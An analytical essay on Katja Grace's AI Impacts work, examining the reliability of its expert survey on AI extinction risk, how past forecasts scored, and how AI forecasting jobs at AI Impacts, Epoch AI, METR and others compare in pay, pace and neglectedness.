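Her other uses for the survey don't need the forecasts to be accurate. She told Wiblin and Harris that it gives people a baseline, so they know that others also think this might happen and can talk about it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, she adds that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, which would be very reassuring if true, but the survey shows it isn't. This seems the best argument for the survey, because it can show whether AI researchers are worried even if they are terrible at forecasting.

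She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing what a technology will do, because any decision to rush or regulate it depends on such a guess. Where there is no good model, she would rather they use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

### Is the 5% real?

News reports in January 2024 focused on the 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* replied that the survey may have been "biased toward an alarmist perspective".

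If worried people are keener to take part, the 15% who answered could be more worried than the 85% who didn't. Grace replies in the FAQ that few people leave the survey once they have started. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. She calculates that even if all the missing respondents were among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk. Their median was also 5%.

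This deals well with people who dropped out, and fairly well with enthusiasts. It is less informative about researchers who find the whole subject silly and deleted the email. The vague invitation should have helped, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a quick way to say why. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to what they thought such research would lead to. It would be well worth running the better test she suggests, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

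Grace and colleagues also compared samples of people who did and didn't reply. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied, but the median risk estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. In one table, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another their median is 5%. These figures can't both be true of the same group, because the first implies a median above 10%.

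The wording is a more serious problem. Besides the general question about good and bad outcomes, each person gets one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that it may not be much, because some people wrote in about other risks. The press soon dropped the distinction. For instance, IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave 5% as the chance of AI "causing human extinction".

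The answers to the three questions were also inconsistent. The median was 5% for the chance that AI advances of any kind cause such a catastrophe, but 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI causes one. The second outcome can't be likelier, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Grace considers the result robust because every version of the question gave a median of 5% or 10%. That is reasonable if the claim is only that researchers don't think the risk is negligible, but the exact number depends on the question.

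People might also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that anyone who meant a tiny number would have put 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave much more than 5%. Her reply is convincing about what the researchers meant, but it doesn't show that their estimates are right. In the Karger study, 88 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

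Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about AI threatening human existence, and calls this a corrective to media hype. This doesn't necessarily contradict Grace's survey, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misuse or jobs. In Grace's 2023 survey, more people thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern (86%) than any other danger on the list.

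Grace also responds to the suspicion that she wants to please her funders, who included Open Philanthropy. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please them. That seems at odds with AI Impacts losing a grant in 2022. She argues more convincingly that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if that meant owing somebody a biased result.

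A more recent survey of AI researchers suggests that the concern is widespread. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted a long way, but the questions were different, and Grace's own results show how much the question can affect the answer.

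### The forecasts against events

Grace expected the forecasts for narrow tasks to be more useful than the distant ones, partly because people could check them within ten years. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked 32 of them after six and a half years. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of the tasks would be possible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were.

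He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the task became possible, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19 in one published version of his analysis and 0.21 in the other. They would have scored 0.26 or more if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, or closer by the same factor.

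That is a decent result, though less impressive than it sounds. Ten out of 32 is 31%, and someone who had given every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.21. But nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right number, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. They were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and games. The task they expected soonest was playing Angry Birds, but respondents in 2023 were still predicting when AI would do it.

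Mathematics has been a much bigger surprise. One task in the 2023 survey was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". According to Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do this. IT Brew reports that the researchers expected the novel in about seven years, which puts the mathematics at around 2050.

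On November 20, 2026, three years after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof doesn't quite meet the survey's wording, because Claude had human help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But the survey asks only when a leading lab could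 achieve something within a year if it tried, and it is hard to believe that AI will need the remaining human help until 2050. The 20-year gap between writing a bestseller and solving such a problem looks even worse, because if AI can solve one alone by about 2027, that gap implies it could have written a bestseller in about 2007.

The 2023 respondents put machines doing every task slightly earlier than this mathematical task. The 2016 results are a reason for caution about bringing the date for every task forward by twenty years as well. Those researchers were too pessimistic about writing and coding but too optimistic about robots, and "every task" includes physical work. AI could be decades early in mathematics but still take a long time to learn physical tasks such as wiring a house.

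## Who the work suits and how it compares with other AI forecasting jobs

It takes an odd skill to work out that pigeons or steamships could be evidence about AI, and Grace thinks that skill may be fairly rare. In the 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, she described the work as being "a bit like a detective". The researcher starts with an open question, such as how important hardware is compared with software, and has to work out what else would give evidence about it. Googling for a method may turn up nothing, which demoralises some people. Others, she said, stay cheerful but still don't do the work well. She said she could be wrong about which skills mattered most, because she hadn't hired many people.

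### The jobs at AI Impacts

AI Impacts has advertised for research analysts and research assistants. The *Research Analyst* advertisement lists planning and carrying out investigations into AI risk, reviewing academic work from several fields, analysing data and writing up the results, with pay of $90,000 to $120,000 a year. The *Research Assistant* advertisement lists finding, organising and checking data for the researchers, building spreadsheets or writing Python code, and summarising sources, with pay of $85,000 to $100,000.

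Neither job requires particular credentials or a record of work on AI risk. Past researchers include a magazine editor, a physics PhD and a few philosophy graduate students. AI Impacts did want analysts to have some past success in research and writing. A large body of clear explanatory writing was a bonus, as was a good record on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores people's forecasts. Grace told Wiblin that the ability to read and think about an unfamiliar subject probably matters more than expertise. Researchers spend a lot of time in fields they don't know well, and can interview an expert when a question requires one.

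The assistant's job seems a good fit for capable people who aren't detectives. Grace said in 2018 that it might be fine for someone to work on projects that others choose. Assistants have less autonomy than analysts and need to be good at working to a specification, but they can earn nearly as much.

The work doesn't suit people who want to master one subject. Grace wrote in 2022 that, as far as she knew, she wasn't an expert on anything. Her projects had included skimming papers on the energy efficiency of albatrosses and "corresponding incredulously with makers of computing benchmarks". The work would also be hard for people who need plenty of colleagues and a settled routine. AI Impacts had two full-time staff then and hadn't had a consistent shared office for years. But its loose structure let it take on people who had something to contribute but struggled with ordinary office life.

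Neither job is a realistic prospect now. Both advertisements were still online in summer 2026, and AI Impacts was accepting applications on a rolling basis but warned that it "may not respond for a long time". The contact for questions was still Rick Korzekwa, whom AI Impacts now lists as a past contributor. The advertisements are probably left over from an earlier hiring round, so the salaries may be out of date.

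### Two hours, then a small project

People don't need a job opening to follow Grace's advice on trying the work. The first step is to spend about two hours writing down what they think will happen with AI, why, and what might change their mind, and then trying to turn this into a consistent picture that they endorse. This should show them which questions are still open for them, and with luck they will be very curious about some of those.

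The next step is a small project. AI Impacts had published lists of projects, including one it had marked as suitable for a person working alone. Grace thought many of them needed little more than the internet. She offered to tell people whether their attempts had gone well, and said AI Impacts was happy to have someone come for a trial of a couple of months. She recommended doing all this before starting a PhD, although she wondered whether this advice only reflected her own lack of desire for stability.

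The two-hour exercise is as useful as ever, but AI Impacts may no longer have time to comment on strangers' projects. Such feedback matters because a beginner can't easily tell whether a piece of research is any good. Grace got it from David Chalmers, who supervised her honours year in Australia. She spent most of that year thinking alone about a problem in philosophy while he checked whether it was going well, and she considers this one of the few useful parts of her formal education. Beginners could post their projects on LessWrong instead, though Grace's own essay drew only a few comments there.

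### The case against a PhD

Grace's main objection to a PhD is that it is slow. She told Wiblin she would hesitate to spend three years on a project when she could get a rough idea in two weeks and move on to the next one. She wants to improve her understanding of many things quickly, and a PhD student may have to go into much more depth than anyone needs to make a decision.

She also granted that a PhD provides research experience and something to fall back on, and she thought some high-level questions would be well worth three years. Her own decision to leave is weak evidence against PhDs in general. She had started hers partly because she thought places like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wouldn't hire her without one. She was unhappy in Pittsburgh and had a chance to do similar work in California anyway. Her department was also open to having her back, so leaving didn't feel final.

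Comparing three years with two weeks is a little unfair, since AI Impacts' own projects have sometimes taken five years. But her case is stronger now than in 2018. Employers now say explicitly that they don't require a PhD. Epoch AI, for example, invites applications "regardless of background, experience, or credentials". AI also changes so quickly that a thesis about current models may be out of date before the student finishes it. A PhD still makes sense for someone who wants an academic career, or whose research question will stay useful for longer, such as how research effort turns into results.

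### What the other employers want

In 2018, Grace thought few people worked on AI forecasting partly because nobody could see how to get into it. She had simply started, hoping people would give her money for it, and they did. There are now ordinary jobs with advertised salaries. Grace said her 2022 argument for joining AI Impacts was also a reason to work at other places that try to understand the situation.

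Epoch AI is the most similar of these. It wants people who enjoy unfamiliar topics and can make numerical estimates from limited information (*Researcher / Senior Researcher*, 2026), which is close to what Grace looked for. METR, a nonprofit that tests what the newest AI models can do and how dangerous they are, advertises by far the highest pay (METR, 2026) and mainly wants engineers. The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to get good forecasts out of people. Its *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst* listing describes designing surveys and turning complicated topics into questions that somebody can later score.

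| Employer | What the work produces | What the employer looks for | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Library pages, surveys and reports on open questions | Research and writing ability, comfort with unfamiliar fields | $85,000–120,000 |
| Epoch AI | Datasets, short data studies, tests of AI, reports | Fast learning, estimation, familiarity with AI trends | $115,000–185,000, or $168,000–300,000 for senior researchers |
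| METR | Test results for new models, and software for running the tests | Strong software engineering, speed, attention to detail | $285,548–503,116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting questions, survey analysis, papers and policy briefs | Research, forecasting and communication skills | $70,000–130,000 |

The lowest salary in METR's range is more than twice the highest in AI Impacts'. METR describes its pay in *Careers* as "competitive with top AI labs", presumably because the labs want the same engineers. Applicants may have to pass a coding test, take-home exercises and an in-person trial of about two days. People at the start of their careers have had easier ways to enter the field. For example, Epoch AI's *Associate Data Analyst* was a part-time remote job in 2025 that paid $30 to $50 an hour.

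The jobs differ in pace as well as pay. AI Impacts now publishes only occasionally. Epoch AI's staff published 38 short studies in 2025, each built around a single graph, along with 40 newsletter issues and 14 longer reports and papers, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). Someone there might spend the week estimating the size of a data centre from satellite images and building permits, and see the result online soon afterwards.

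At METR, the work follows new model releases. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes running a model on a set of tasks, reading the transcripts closely enough to spot bugs, and writing up the results for AI companies, regulators and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute works to a monthly cycle set by its surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute also surveys members of the public.

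Metaculus analysts combine their own research with the views of experts and of the site's forecasters. Some of their reports are public, but others are confidential and go to influential organisations that have a decision to make, according to the job advert *Research Analyst, AI Forecasting*. The confidential work would be an odd fit for anyone attracted by AI Impacts' openness. Grace accepts that some research is better done privately, but says AI Impacts doesn't do that kind. Metaculus has also advertised a job for people with a deeper knowledge of AI, *Quantitative Research Analyst, AI Forecasting*, which involves building mathematical models of where AI is going.

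The AI Futures Project does the most speculative work of the group. Its researchers write detailed scenarios, the best known of which is *AI 2027*, and model when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve. This work probably suits people who share Grace's interest in the large questions but would rather commit to a whole scenario than answer one small question at a time.

### How soon mistakes show

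Forecasters can improve when they find out quickly that they were wrong, and most of the other jobs give faster feedback than AI Impacts. For example, a survey by the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's scores on several tests by the end of 2025, so the answers were known within about a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

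One LEAP forecast was corrected even faster. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the institute asked what the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would be by the end of the year. The record was then an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

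The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. Nobody can score that forecast for a long time, unless it happens much sooner. Meanwhile, the institute can see whether individual panellists change their minds, which is harder in Grace's surveys because each one draws a new sample. It asked panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. Experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 on average. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89. They had more to correct, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most.

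Readers can spot mistakes in method sooner than wrong forecasts if researchers publish enough detail. LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute then mistakenly reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. A post on the EA Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), pointed this out within days of the launch, and the institute changed its wording.

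AI Impacts publishes its data too, so readers can find errors in a bridge length or a syphilis death rate, but they can't easily check whether patterns from old technologies apply to AI. If Grace is wrong about how likely a sudden jump is, that may not be clear until one happens. Some people would find it frustrating to spend years on a question like that, however important, and would be happier testing models or collecting data.

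### Who uses the results

In 2022, Grace knew of someone at Open Philanthropy who was asking for help with these questions. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and it gets some of that help from Epoch AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's grants for AI governance and policy, said in Epoch AI's impact report that his organization's AI strategy depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and that Epoch AI's work often supplied the numbers for its estimates. Epoch AI chose which praise to print, and Muehlhauser didn't name a grant that had changed as a result. Still, his account supports Grace's argument more directly than the evidence she could offer Wiblin in 2018.

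Epoch AI has also advised the EU's AI Office, the British government's AI Security Institute and investors such as Sequoia Capital. Some of its customers are the companies whose progress it tracks. OpenAI commissioned the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind paid for a report on AI in 2030. Epoch AI publishes a list of its funders and conflicts of interest, which people who care about independence can check before applying.

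METR's test results appear in the reports that AI companies publish about their new models, and governments use them when setting policy. METR admits it doesn't yet run its tests quickly or reliably enough for regulators to write them into law. The Forecasting Research Institute has to do more to find its audience. The duties of its *Strategy Fellow* include explaining how a LEAP result fits into the current policy debate and working out which policymakers and journalists matter.

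These organisations also use one another's work. METR measures an AI model, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict METR's next measurement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he and his colleagues used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to estimate how fast AI software is improving, and put the estimate into their own model. This resembles the tree of large and small questions that Grace wanted AI Impacts to build, except that no single group is in charge of it. So nobody has the job of noticing when a new answer to a small question should change the answer to a large one, though AI Impacts didn't always manage that either.

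### What AI tools have changed

Researchers in this field now use the technology they study. In 2026, Epoch AI advertised for a researcher to test AI on ordinary office work (*Researcher, Evaluations*) and said the role "makes heavy use of AI tools". AI can also make forecasts itself. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of research on forecasting bots, found that the models behind them were improving by about 0.9 points a month. A well-designed system for searching for information and combining forecasts improved results about as much as nine months of that progress. Most bot-makers who won prizes in autumn 2025 (86%) combined several forecasts into one.

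Current models can do much of what AI Impacts wanted from an assistant well, such as summarising papers, writing short Python scripts and proofreading. A person with a good question can probably get further alone in two weeks than Grace could in 2018. Her small project is now a better test of the detective skill, because less of the time goes on finding and tidying data. For the same reason, willingness to tidy data is no longer much of a qualification. Checking is still valuable, particularly for strange old records like the penicillin figures, where a model could easily produce a neat answer from bad data.

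Jobs measuring AI have become harder as AI has improved. METR wrote in its 2026 job advert that its time-horizon test was close to its limit and that it was working on a replacement. By November it had a replacement that could measure much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports results of up to 27 hours for public models. The work now also includes security. Epoch AI's jobs page in late November 2026, *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, lists a job for an engineer to build hacking tests and secure them "against AI escape".

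### Is the field still neglected?

Grace told Wiblin in 2018 that this kind of research was "just so neglected", and in 2022 she still thought that far more labour went into intervening than into this research. AI forecasting as a whole is less neglected now than when AI Impacts had two people. In 2025 Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff, raised $10.3 million (40% more than in 2024) and spent $5 million. At the end of 2022, AI Impacts had seven staff and was spending roughly $1 million to $1.6 million a year, judging by how long it expected its money to last. Epoch AI alone now spends at least three times as much, and METR and the Forecasting Research Institute add to the field's total.

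The field is still small compared with climate science. Whether it has grown faster than work on intervening depends partly on how one counts METR. Its staff are working to understand the situation when they measure a model, but they are arguably intervening when they help a regulator act on the result.

Most of the growth has been in measurement. Epoch AI's plans for 2026 were largely about chips, data centres and tests of AI, and METR studies models that already exist. Few of the new jobs involve the less measurable questions on Grace's 2022 list, such as whether people would be safe with AI that doesn't pursue goals, or whether anyone can describe a plausible future that goes well. The AI Futures Project's scenarios come fairly close to addressing the second question. LEAP covers some of the dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*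 for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of the world's population, but a survey like that collects opinions people already have.

Funders may have good reasons for preferring measurement. They can see what they are getting when they pay for a database of chips, but an essay on whether AI without goals would be safe is much harder to judge. Hardly anyone is hiring for the research that is still most neglected. A person who wants to do it in late 2026 will probably have to start as Grace did, by doing some of it and hoping that somebody will pay for more.
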